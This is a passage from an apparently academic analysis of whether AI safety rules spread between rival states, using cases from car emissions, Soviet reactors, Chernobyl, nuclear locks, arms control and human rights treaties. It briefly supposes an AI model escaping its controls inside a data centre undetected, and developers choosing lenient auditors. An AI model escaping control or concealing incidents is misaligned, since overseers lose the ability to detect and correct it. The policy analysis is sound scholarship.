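But the California effect may not extend far beyond products such as cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied American states' spending on reducing pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Perkins and Neumayer also limit their conclusion to product standards. They think a race to the bottom is more plausible for process standards, which govern how a factory operates. An importing country can test a car at the border, but it can learn little from the car about how much the factory polluted.

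Some AI safety rules cover features of the product, such as labelling generated images or refusing dangerous requests, and a foreign buyer can check these. Others cover the developer's process, such as protecting a model from theft during training or testing it before staff use it internally. A state would have to demand documents or inspections to check these, and a rival has good reasons to refuse.

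### China adopts European limits

China adopted the European exhaust limits in 2000. In the early 1990s, its carmakers had sold almost all their cars at home and exported the few others mainly to developing countries that had no exhaust limits. Foreign carmakers could enter China only through joint ventures in which they owned at most half. To explain the change, Saikawa interviewed 41 people, including 18 car industry managers. They said that firms that already had the cleaner technology lobbied the government to adopt the limits. Many domestic firms strongly opposed the limits, but the government wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry.

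This fits the California effect fairly well, although exports cannot have been the only reason, because China still exported so few cars. The hope of future exports and the domestic aims probably mattered more. The strict rule also helped some Chinese firms against others. A few Chinese laboratories might similarly support an AI safety rule if they could already meet it and their competitors could not.

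The case provides less evidence about rivalry. China was an authoritarian state adopting a foreign standard, but it did not expect to fight the EU, and cleaner exhausts gave nobody a military advantage. Following European rules may have been politically easier for China than following American ones, which could be an advantage of rules set by a third party. If American and Chinese companies must meet the same EU standard to sell in Europe, neither government has to copy its rival, and neither country's companies lose ground to the other's there.

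### Western safety equipment on a Soviet reactor

A Cold War case comes closer to true rivalry. In the late 1960s Finland negotiated to buy two nuclear reactors from the Soviet Union for a site at Loviisa, east of Helsinki. Sjoblom and Toivola recount in *Operations experience in Finland* that Finnish safety requirements differed from Soviet practice in several respects. The two sides agreed to add a gas-tight containment, a sealed structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, "according to the Western philosophy". Loviisa also got more automation than the Soviet plants its design was based on. It had four sets of some equipment, such as emergency cooling pumps and diesel generators, and each set could do the whole job.

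The containment was difficult to fit. The Soviet design used six large horizontal steam generators, so the structure had to be unusually wide. Some components would not have survived accident conditions in an ordinary containment, and redesigning them would have taken too long, so the builders chose a containment that uses ice to condense escaping steam and keep the pressure down. According to Fortum, the plant's operator, the builders made the steel containment and ice condensers under licence from the American company Westinghouse, and the control systems were also Western. The first unit began production in 1977 and the second in 1980.

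A Soviet state supplier thus accepted a Western safety standard, using technology from its main rival, to make a sale. But there is little sign that the sale changed Soviet practice at home. About two decades later, Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, noted that many of Loviisa's key safety components still differed from those of a standard plant of the same type, and its main coolant pumps were the only ones of their kind.

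Bradford's last condition helps explain why the changes stayed in Finland. Companies build nuclear plants one at a time, so a supplier can make one plant safer for a demanding customer without changing the others. A carmaker spends much more to make two versions of a car because it has to maintain two production lines.

European demand is more likely to lead to AI testing worldwide than to filtering worldwide. A developer that offers a model through an online service can easily apply stricter filters to European users than to everyone else. But a dangerous-capability test examines the underlying model, which is usually the same everywhere. Once a developer has paid for the test, its findings apply to every copy.

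### What Europe requires of Chinese developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

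The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow what amounts to a frontier safety framework. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no major Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

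Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Chinese developers do so, because much of the required documentation goes to regulators and not to the public. An earlier privacy dispute gives some reason to doubt it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

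Expectations were higher before the Act became law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's rules would probably spread both through companies and through foreign laws. They thought the rules were especially likely to spread through large American companies with "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring.

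Some of this has happened. Several large American developers signed the code, but the leading ones had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so their signatures do not show that Europe changed their behaviour. Some states, including Vietnam and Kazakhstan, have passed AI laws with European features. The forecast about high-risk systems is untested because the EU has postponed the relevant duties. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) says the Brussels effect still leads multinational companies to adopt EU rules, but it names no company that has done so.

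### Downloadable models weaken the lever

Market access gives a regulator strong leverage over a developer only if the developer would lose something without it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a company hosting its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A company that has released the weights can't recall them, and users can modify the safeguards.

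If the EU barred a Chinese developer from offering its online service, European companies could keep using any model weights they had already downloaded. The developer would lose its fees from the service, but it would lose no usage fees from people who run the model themselves, because they pay none. Regulators could more easily fine the European companies that build products on the model, but those companies did not train it and may be unable to run the tests that its developer skipped.

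The threat of losing European sales still has some force because Chinese laboratories increasingly need foreign customers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say they heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese laboratories earned little at home from text-based services and that a growing share of their revenue came from abroad. But according to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, so the threat would probably matter less to it.

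Beijing's own policy could change how much influence foreign regulators have over Chinese laboratories. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on exports of advanced models, although laboratory leaders told the researchers they had felt no pressure to stop releasing weights. Foreign regulators would gain influence over laboratories that moved their best models to paid online services, but they would have none if Beijing kept those models out of foreign markets entirely.

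### When competition spreads laxity

Competition can also weaken safety rules. In a race to the bottom, a government relaxes a rule to help its companies, other governments do the same, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In regulatory chill, governments keep their existing rules but hesitate to add new ones for fear of losing business.

Simmons doubts that races to the bottom are common in finance. A large financial centre has little reason to give up a rule it prefers when a small one undercuts it, though small centres may still undercut each other. Her argument is weaker for AI because the United States and China are closer to equals, and falling behind could harm either country's security as well as its business. In the payoff model, a larger r can mean that a state that would have adopted a rule alone now adopts it only if assured that its rival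 will too.

To show that a race is happening, a researcher needs evidence that a government weakened or abandoned a rule because of a rival. Evidence that the rival then did the same would strengthen the case. Politicians' statements are relevant but not sufficient, since companies that dislike regulation for other reasons can also argue that "we must beat China".

The EU is the clearest recent example of a government relaxing its timetable. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

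The University of Turku analysis links the amendment partly to worries that heavy compliance costs would damage Europe's competitiveness, since its AI industry relies on small companies and startups. But it also mentions bottlenecks in implementing the rules, which could have caused a delay even without foreign competition. Although the amendment postponed some duties, it also banned apps that create fake nude images. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI and are separate from the Act's testing requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models.

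US officials state the competitive motive openly. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 opposed a new federal AI regulator and sought to override state laws. Its stated aim was "ensuring American AI dominance". The framework is good evidence of how the government justified its position, but weaker evidence that rivalry caused it, because the Turku analysis also describes a long American preference for limited regulation and years of lobbying by technology companies. The government might have resisted strict rules even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry probably made that resistance easier to defend, but nobody has measured how much difference it made.

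China also shows little sign of loosening its rules in response to its rivals, as a full race to the bottom would require. It continued to issue rules for particular uses of AI in 2025 and early 2026, while the United States and the EU were looking for ways to lighten theirs. Regulatory chill is harder to rule out, especially in China, because a rule that officials never propose leaves few traces.

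### Does scarce computing power make Chinese laboratories test less?

American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. They said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power.

The argument is plausible because testing a large model takes computing power that a laboratory could otherwise use for training or for paying customers, and that power is harder to spare when chips are scarce. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes engineers away from other work. In the payoff model, scarcity raises c. Falling behind American competitors could also make any delay seem more dangerous, which would raise r.

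But Graylin and colleagues give no measurements to support the claim. They do not say how much computing power a Chinese laboratory spends on safety tests, or name a test that a laboratory cancelled for lack of chips. Some of the people making the argument may also have stood to gain from it, since the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

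Another finding from the same visit was that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and that regulators paid more attention to political content than to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This suggests that the main problem may be that laboratories see too little benefit in testing for these dangers, rather than that they have too few chips. Extra chips would make testing easier, but a laboratory with no reason to test would probably use them to train a better model. Scarcity also does not always prevent laboratories from taking precautions that weaken a model. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from a model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test.

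Comparing laboratories that have different amounts of computing power but follow the same Chinese rules would give better evidence. If a shortage of computing power is what limits safety testing, laboratories with more chips should devote a larger share of their computing to it, and a laboratory should test more after it gains access to a large new cluster. Huawei planned to make its largest AI computing system, the Atlas 950, fully available in the last quarter of 2026. This could allow such a comparison if the system's users published how much computing they used for testing.

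## Do governments learn safety practices from their rivals?

A laboratory or government has to believe that safety tests are worth running, even if more computing power makes them cheaper. Another country's experience could change that belief, a process diffusion researchers call learning. Learning is harder between rivals because each has to judge whether the other is telling the truth.

### How much should a rival's report change a government's mind?

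The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a practice, such as testing models before release, prevents serious accidents. A foreign laboratory then reports that the practice caught a dangerous fault. The chance of such a report is 60% if the practice works and 10% if it doesn't, since tests sometimes raise false alarms.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the government's new belief:

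(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Now suppose the report comes from a rival, and there is an even chance that the rival would send it whether or not the practice works, perhaps to slow the government's own laboratories. The chance of receiving the report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the practice works and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it doesn't. The same report raises the government's belief only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.44), or about 27%.

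Repeating the report would not help. If the rival is either always honest or always sends the same message, a second favourable report would lower the government's belief slightly, to about 25%, because a dishonest rival would send favourable reports every time. A reason to trust the source would help much more. If the government put the chance of a dishonest report at 10% instead of 50%, a single report would raise its belief to about 46%.

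Governments may learn more from a rival's accidents than from its advice. Advice could be meant to mislead, but no government would destroy its own reactor to deceive a competitor, so other states can take an accident that the rival cannot hide more or less at face value. Costly precautions are less convincing than such an accident but more convincing than advice alone. A laboratory that delays a valuable model to run tests loses money, which makes its stated belief in testing more credible.

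### Governments filter the lessons

Even honest evidence does not persuade everyone equally. In the example, an official who began with a belief of 5% would reach only 24% after the trustworthy report. Gilardi (2010) makes the same point about tax cuts in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* A politician who is sure that tax cuts reduce revenue can weigh strong contrary evidence rationally and still think that they do.

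He tested this idea on cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He compared pairs of countries to see whether one was more likely to cut benefits if the other had already done so with good results. On average, neither the effect on unemployment nor the effect on elections seemed to matter, but left-wing and right-wing governments responded differently. If unemployment had fallen in the country that cut benefits first, a government made up entirely of left-wing parties was about 7 percentage points more likely to follow. Right-wing governments showed no clear response to unemployment, but were about 4 points more likely to follow if the governing party abroad had gained votes.

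Gilardi's explanation is that right-wing governments wanted the cuts regardless of the evidence on jobs. He could not measure what officials believed, so he inferred it from their party. Still, the result suggests that governments look for political lessons as well as technical ones. Chinese officials do not face competitive elections, but they might want to know whether a foreign safety rule slowed the industry or embarrassed the government that wrote it.

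Ideology can also stop officials from looking at evidence at all. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments embedded in surveys of American local officials. The surveys described zoning and home foreclosure policies that other cities had tried and asked whether the officials wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested. They were less reluctant when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

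An experiment also helps to rule out the possibility that governments arrived at the same policy independently. *How do public officials learn about policy* points out that this is more likely among governments run by the same party, because their voters often have similar demands. Butler and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what each official read. But officials who ask for more information about a policy may not adopt it, and American mayors of different parties, unlike the leaders of some rival states, do not expect to fight a war with each other. The finding about fellow party members still suggests that a Chinese official might take a warning more seriously from a Chinese scientist than from an American laboratory.

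Officials also take mental shortcuts. Weyland (2007), in *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, used field research in five countries to study how Chile's private pension system spread. He found three shortcuts that psychologists had documented in experiments:

- Availability means giving too much weight to vivid information that happens to be at hand. Bolivia's budget director had been looking for a way to contain pension costs when she heard the architect of Chile's reform speak at a business conference. Alternatives from Europe got little attention.
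- Representativeness means reading too much into a small sample. Many officials took the high early returns of Chile's pension funds as proof that the design was better.
- Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point. Bolivia and El Salvador copied Chile closely, even though their formal labour markets and capital markets were much less developed.

Brazil and Costa Rica, which had more experts of their own, considered a wider range of evidence and changed the design more. Similarly, a government with its own AI testing institute could repeat a foreign test and drop the parts that don't work, whereas one without such expertise may have to copy the whole test or ignore it.

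Some researchers think these patterns can arise without mental shortcuts. *Rational learning and bounded learning in the diffusion of policy innovations* applied a model of rational learning to developing countries' decisions to open up trade. Neighbours and striking successes were particularly influential in that model too. Studying nearby countries first may be sensible for a government with limited time.

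It is unclear whether rivalry makes the United States and China more or less likely to learn safety practices from each other. Ideology and mistrust should make each country give less weight to the other's lessons. But rivals also watch each other closely, so news of an American safety test may reach Beijing sooner than news of a better test in a smaller country.

### Chernobyl, an accident that could not be hidden

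On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet authorities announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Other governments could tell from the fallout that something had gone badly wrong, without having to trust the Soviet government.

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted this at first. In 1992 they revised their view and gave much more weight to design faults, including control rods that could briefly increase the reactor's power as they were inserted. So even when a government cannot hide an accident from its rivals, it may control much of the explanation they receive.

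Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type. They used more highly enriched fuel, added material that absorbs neutrons, redesigned the control rods and made emergency shutdown faster. These changes were important for safety, but they mostly show a state learning from its own accident, which is not diffusion.

A better example comes from the United States. According to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), the country shut down the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons because of safety concerns after Chernobyl. One of these, at Hanford in Washington State, used graphite to slow neutrons, as the Chernobyl reactor did. A rival's accident seems to have changed American practice even in a weapons programme, though the decision was probably easier because the United States already had a large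 stock of plutonium.

Chernobyl also led nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. It drew on the experience of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that US companies had created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. WANO's members share incident reports and send teams of experienced staff to review each other's plants.

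Cooperation on nuclear safety through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was easier than cooperation on AI would be, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and Soviet plants did not compete with American ones for customers. WANO keeps its plant reviews confidential, which encourages members to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much practice has changed. WANO is also a weak test of whether rivals learn from each other, because relations between the Soviet and Western blocs were already improving quickly when it was founded in 1989.

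AI accidents are also easier to hide than nuclear ones. Radiation crosses borders and sets off alarms, but if a model escapes its controls inside a company's data centre, there may be nothing for a foreign government to detect. States can learn from such an accident only if the developer reports it or someone leaks the news, and they must then decide whether to trust the account.

### The United States tells the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

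States sometimes share a safety practice deliberately, as the United States did with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from a higher authority. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (6 June 1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces.

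The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions publicly at an arms-control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet officials had some reason to believe him, because the United States was paying to fit the locks to its own weapons.

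At the time, the Soviet Union relied heavily on people to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Special units guarded the warheads, which were often stored away from the missiles. Soviet forces later had their own coded locks, which Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described in the 1990s.

That order of events is consistent with learning, but it does not show how much the American disclosure contributed. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear that an officer might use a weapon without permission, and their engineers could have invented a coded lock themselves. The case is stronger evidence that a state will offer a safety idea to its main rival than that the rival adopted it because of the offer.

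### When does a state help its rival?

The United States did not always help rivals with nuclear safety, even when it would have benefited from a safer rival. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain why in "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), which compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have tried to learn about AI from nuclear history, Ding's main factors are the technology's complexity and how much the two sides trust each other.

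A speech or a diagram can be enough to spread a simple safety device, such as a coded lock. Once engineers know that the lock is possible and roughly how it works, they can design one for their own weapons. More advanced devices sit deep inside the warhead, and fitting them takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may not realize that a detail matters until a colleague gets it wrong.

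Scientists therefore have to work together to pass on this know-how, and each side risks revealing secrets about its weapons. In a passage quoted in Asia Experts Forum's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding writes that close technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge". His argument reverses the usual order, in which governments come to trust each other before their scientists cooperate.

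The history of the 1990s fits this fairly well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years, much of the time on securing nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories also began contacts in the mid-1990s, but these had little time to develop. They broke down by 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States never shared its advanced locks with China.

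Ding's explanation is plausible, but a few cases are not enough to distinguish it from a simpler one. Russia in the 1990s was poor, on fairly good terms with Washington and at risk of losing track of its nuclear material. The United States might have helped under those conditions even if the laboratories had not yet built up much trust.

Ding's distinction suggests that some AI safety practices will spread much more easily than others. A laboratory can publish a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and a rival can use it the next day. Measuring a model's full abilities takes more skill, and testers probably learn some of it only by working with people who have done it before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also applies Ding's findings to the idea of "permissive action links for AI". Rivals would find such locks hard to share if explaining how they worked meant revealing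 how the model worked.

### Does safety help strengthen a rival's arsenal?

A natural objection is that a safer weapon is also more useful. A government that fears accidents or mutiny may store its warheads far from its missiles. With reliable locks on the warheads, it can spread them among more bases and have them ready to fire sooner. Kennedy's order to install locks covered weapons the United States had yet to send to NATO commands as well as those already there, so the locks accompanied further deployment.

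Helping a rival with safety can also give it technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry owes much of its growth to systematically acquiring foreign nuclear technology. It adds that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up.

Ding disagrees about the safety record. Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, quotes him as saying that China has "achieved a remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation. The two views are partly compatible, because regulators can fall behind without a serious accident. But if Ding is right, foreign technology may have made China's nuclear industry both safer and stronger, which is the trade-off the objection predicts.

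The objection is much weaker for simple devices such as the early locks, and a rival can even receive help while reducing its arsenal. Under a deal that von Hippel and colleagues describe, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads into fuel for American power plants between 1993 and 2013. The United States also paid for secure storage of plutonium from dismantled Soviet warheads.

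A state deciding whether to help a rival with safety has to weigh how much its own risk falls when the rival has fewer accidents against how much stronger the rival becomes. In AI, a method for reporting incidents would probably be worth sharing, since it does little to improve a model. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a harder case, because an army would want it too.

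### Arms-control experts during the Cold War

Experts can sometimes persuade a rival state when their own government cannot. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how ideas about nuclear arms control spread from American experts to the Soviet Union. Adler calls these experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it.

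They argued that missile defences could make both sides less safe. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. The American government adopted this reasoning as a basis for negotiations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

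Persuading the Soviet side took years. Adler cites the Norwegian strategist Johan Holst's observation that Western delegates at early arms-control talks often expected to win over the Eastern delegates by logical argument. Scientists from both sides had been discussing nuclear weapons privately at the Pugwash conferences since 1957, but in June 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the American case against missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey.

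The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was negotiated, so it is not diffusion in the strict sense. The earlier change in Soviet thinking about missile defences could count as diffusion if American arguments caused it. But Soviet leaders may also have worried about the cost of missile defences or about losing a race to build them. To tell these explanations apart, historians need to know what Soviet officials said to each other.

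Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks for that kind of evidence. According to Abrams's (2001) review, the book traces Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, the ABM Treaty and Gorbachev's reforms, and compares the influence of scientists and doctors with other explanations. Abrams found the case for their influence strong, though he had helped lead the doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Evangelista has since said in an ISSF forum that newer research gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than he could.

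Evangelista also argued that a centralised state can be both harder and easier to influence. Outsiders had few ways to reach Soviet leaders, but an idea that did reach them could become policy quickly. In the United States, activists could approach many members of Congress, but opponents had just as many places to block an idea.

The career of the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov shows how much access mattered. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in many of these events, recount that Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser once Gorbachev took power the following March. Velikhov had also founded a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with American colleagues. In its studies, the committee advised the Soviet Union to develop cheaper countermeasures to President Reagan's planned missile defence system rather than copy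 it.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. Reagan did not join him, and American opponents of a test ban said the Soviet Union could hide explosions in deep caverns. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan that July with instruments that could tell explosions from earthquakes.

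Soviet openness made an impression in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree until six years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the scientists signed their agreement, so the monitoring project could not have caused the pause. At most it helped persuade him to extend the pause and gave Americans a better reason to believe he was keeping to it.

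### What AI expert networks pass on

Several networks bring together Chinese and Western AI experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help design weapons of mass destruction.

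The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling those systems once they are in use. More than 100 people took part in the conference, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions. The document suggests that even competitors have an interest in sharing some of this work.

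Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a more formal link to governments through its advisory panel. The panel includes a Chinese nominee, and Yao has been one of the report's senior advisers. The report does not recommend particular policies.

Participants in these networks mainly share knowledge that can be written down, such as definitions, warnings, research questions and summaries of published results. They do not normally exchange unreleased models or confidential test results. In Ding's terms, they pass on little tacit knowledge, although the meetings could build some of the trust needed for closer work.

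Chinese involvement could also make the evidence more persuasive in Beijing. In the belief-updating example, a report became much more convincing when the government had less reason to suspect its source. A document that Chinese scientists helped write is harder to dismiss as an American attempt to slow China down. Similarly, American involvement could make a warning from a Chinese laboratory look less like propaganda in Washington.

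The networks might also help states prepare for an agreement, as arms-control experts did before the 1972 ABM Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that major powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement until they share an understanding of "AI stability" and of the benefits of collective restraint. The red lines are a first attempt at such an understanding, but are much less precise than the theory behind the ABM Treaty.

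There is some evidence that the Chinese participants can reach senior officials. In June 2024 Xi Jinping wrote personally to Yao to praise his teaching and research. But the letter was not about the red lines, and access to a leader does not show that the leader took the advice.

There is less evidence of influence on policy. A Chinese rule that borrowed a definition from one of these documents would be good evidence of it, especially if the rule's drafters had attended the meetings. Signatures on a joint statement are weaker evidence, since experts who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks are probably worried about them already, and the meeting may not have changed their views.

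In July 2026, Graylin and colleagues noted that Chinese regulators were still focused on political content. This suggests that the dialogues, which had begun nearly three years earlier, had not yet done much to change official priorities. The dialogues may need more time, since fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty.

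## What happens when authoritarian states adopt foreign norms for the sake of standing?

Emulation, in which a government adopts a rule to gain standing, could help AI safety rules spread between rivals because neither side has to trust the other's evidence. But a government seeking approval may only need to appear to follow the rule.

### How a norm spreads

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide a norm's life into three stages.

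First, campaigners try to persuade governments, and many fail. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was so shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince generals to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

A norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it, though Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. Which states adopt it also matters. A ban on landmines achieves little without the countries that make them, so support from Britain and France, both producers, was especially important in mid-1997. About 60 states supported the ban that May and 124 by December, even though the United States refused to join.

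After the tipping point, a "norm cascade" begins, in which states adopt the norm quickly and often without any demand for it at home. Their leaders may want to gain foreign approval that strengthens them domestically, to fit in, or to be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues put less weight on campaigners and more on imitation. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), they imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on a remote island. They predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, whether or not the island needed them, because the world expects a state to have them. On this view, decoupling is normal because governments copy a standard model of the modern state, parts of which don't suit their circumstances or budgets.

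The history of women's suffrage shows how researchers can recognise emulation. Finnemore and Sikkink report that twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, none without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no such pressure. Timing can also help to rule out learning, since a government that copies a policy before the policy has produced results cannot be responding to them.

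### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties provide the largest body of evidence on authoritarian states that adopt norms for approval. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compares treaty membership with conduct on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years.

Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had slightly better records than those that had not. About 47% of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of those with none. Hathaway found that average torture practices were almost indistinguishable between countries that had ratified the torture convention and those that had not. China was one of the countries that had ratified it despite well-documented abuses.

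She then controlled for other influences on a country's conduct, such as wealth, war and level of democracy. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several seemed to be associated with worse ones. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better conduct.

Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty also expresses a position. If other states reward that position but do little to check a government's conduct, the government can gain the reward without changing how it behaves. It may even face less pressure to reform. But she warns that the results do not prove that treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

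*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and also found that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show. In 1994, Amnesty International described repression in Iraq as extreme and systematic, though Iraq had by then ratified five of the six main treaties. Yet countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations tended to have better human rights practices. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that the treaties did little directly but gave activists a standard to hold governments to.

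Later work casts doubt on the bleakest of these findings. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, so a government could receive a worse score for the same behaviour. After adjusting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved since the early 1980s, and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better practices, not worse ones. Incident reporting for AI could create the same problem, because a country that starts looking for AI accidents will probably record more of them even if its laboratories have become safer.

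AI safety also differs from human rights in who could be harmed, which should make enforcement easier. Other states suffer little direct harm when a government mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to police human rights treaties. A dangerous AI system could hurt people abroad, which gives foreign governments a stronger motive to check compliance.

### Why cheats invited election observers

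Election observation is a more puzzling case, because a government that plans to rig a vote is inviting people who may expose the fraud. The political scientist Susan Hyde set out to explain this in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), using data on elections from 1960 to 2006. Observers were rare at the start of that period, but by the end they attended about four in five national elections.

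Hyde argues that governments with honest intentions began inviting election observers to prove their sincerity, when aid and recognition increasingly depended on being democratic. As more of them did so, refusing observers looked increasingly suspicious.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all governments plan an honest election and half plan to cheat. If only 20% of the honest ones invite observers and no cheats do, a government that refuses still has a 44% chance of being honest. Once 95% of the honest ones invite observers, that chance falls to about 5%, which gives cheats a strong reason to invite observers too and hope they don't get caught. If 70% of them do so, a government that invites observers has only a 58% chance of being honest, so an invitation is now only weak evidence of honesty.

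But the observers still had some effect. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, monitors visited polling stations chosen almost at random. Hyde found that the incumbent's first-round vote share was about six percentage points lower at those stations than at the ones nobody visited. Officials probably cheated less when foreigners were watching. A norm that a government adopts for show can therefore change its conduct if the government lets in independent observers.

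Some governments responded by finding friendlier observers. Monitors from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, praised Ukraine's presidential run-off in November 2004, while observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found serious fraud. AI developers could similarly satisfy a demand for outside audits by choosing auditors who are unlikely to find anything wrong.

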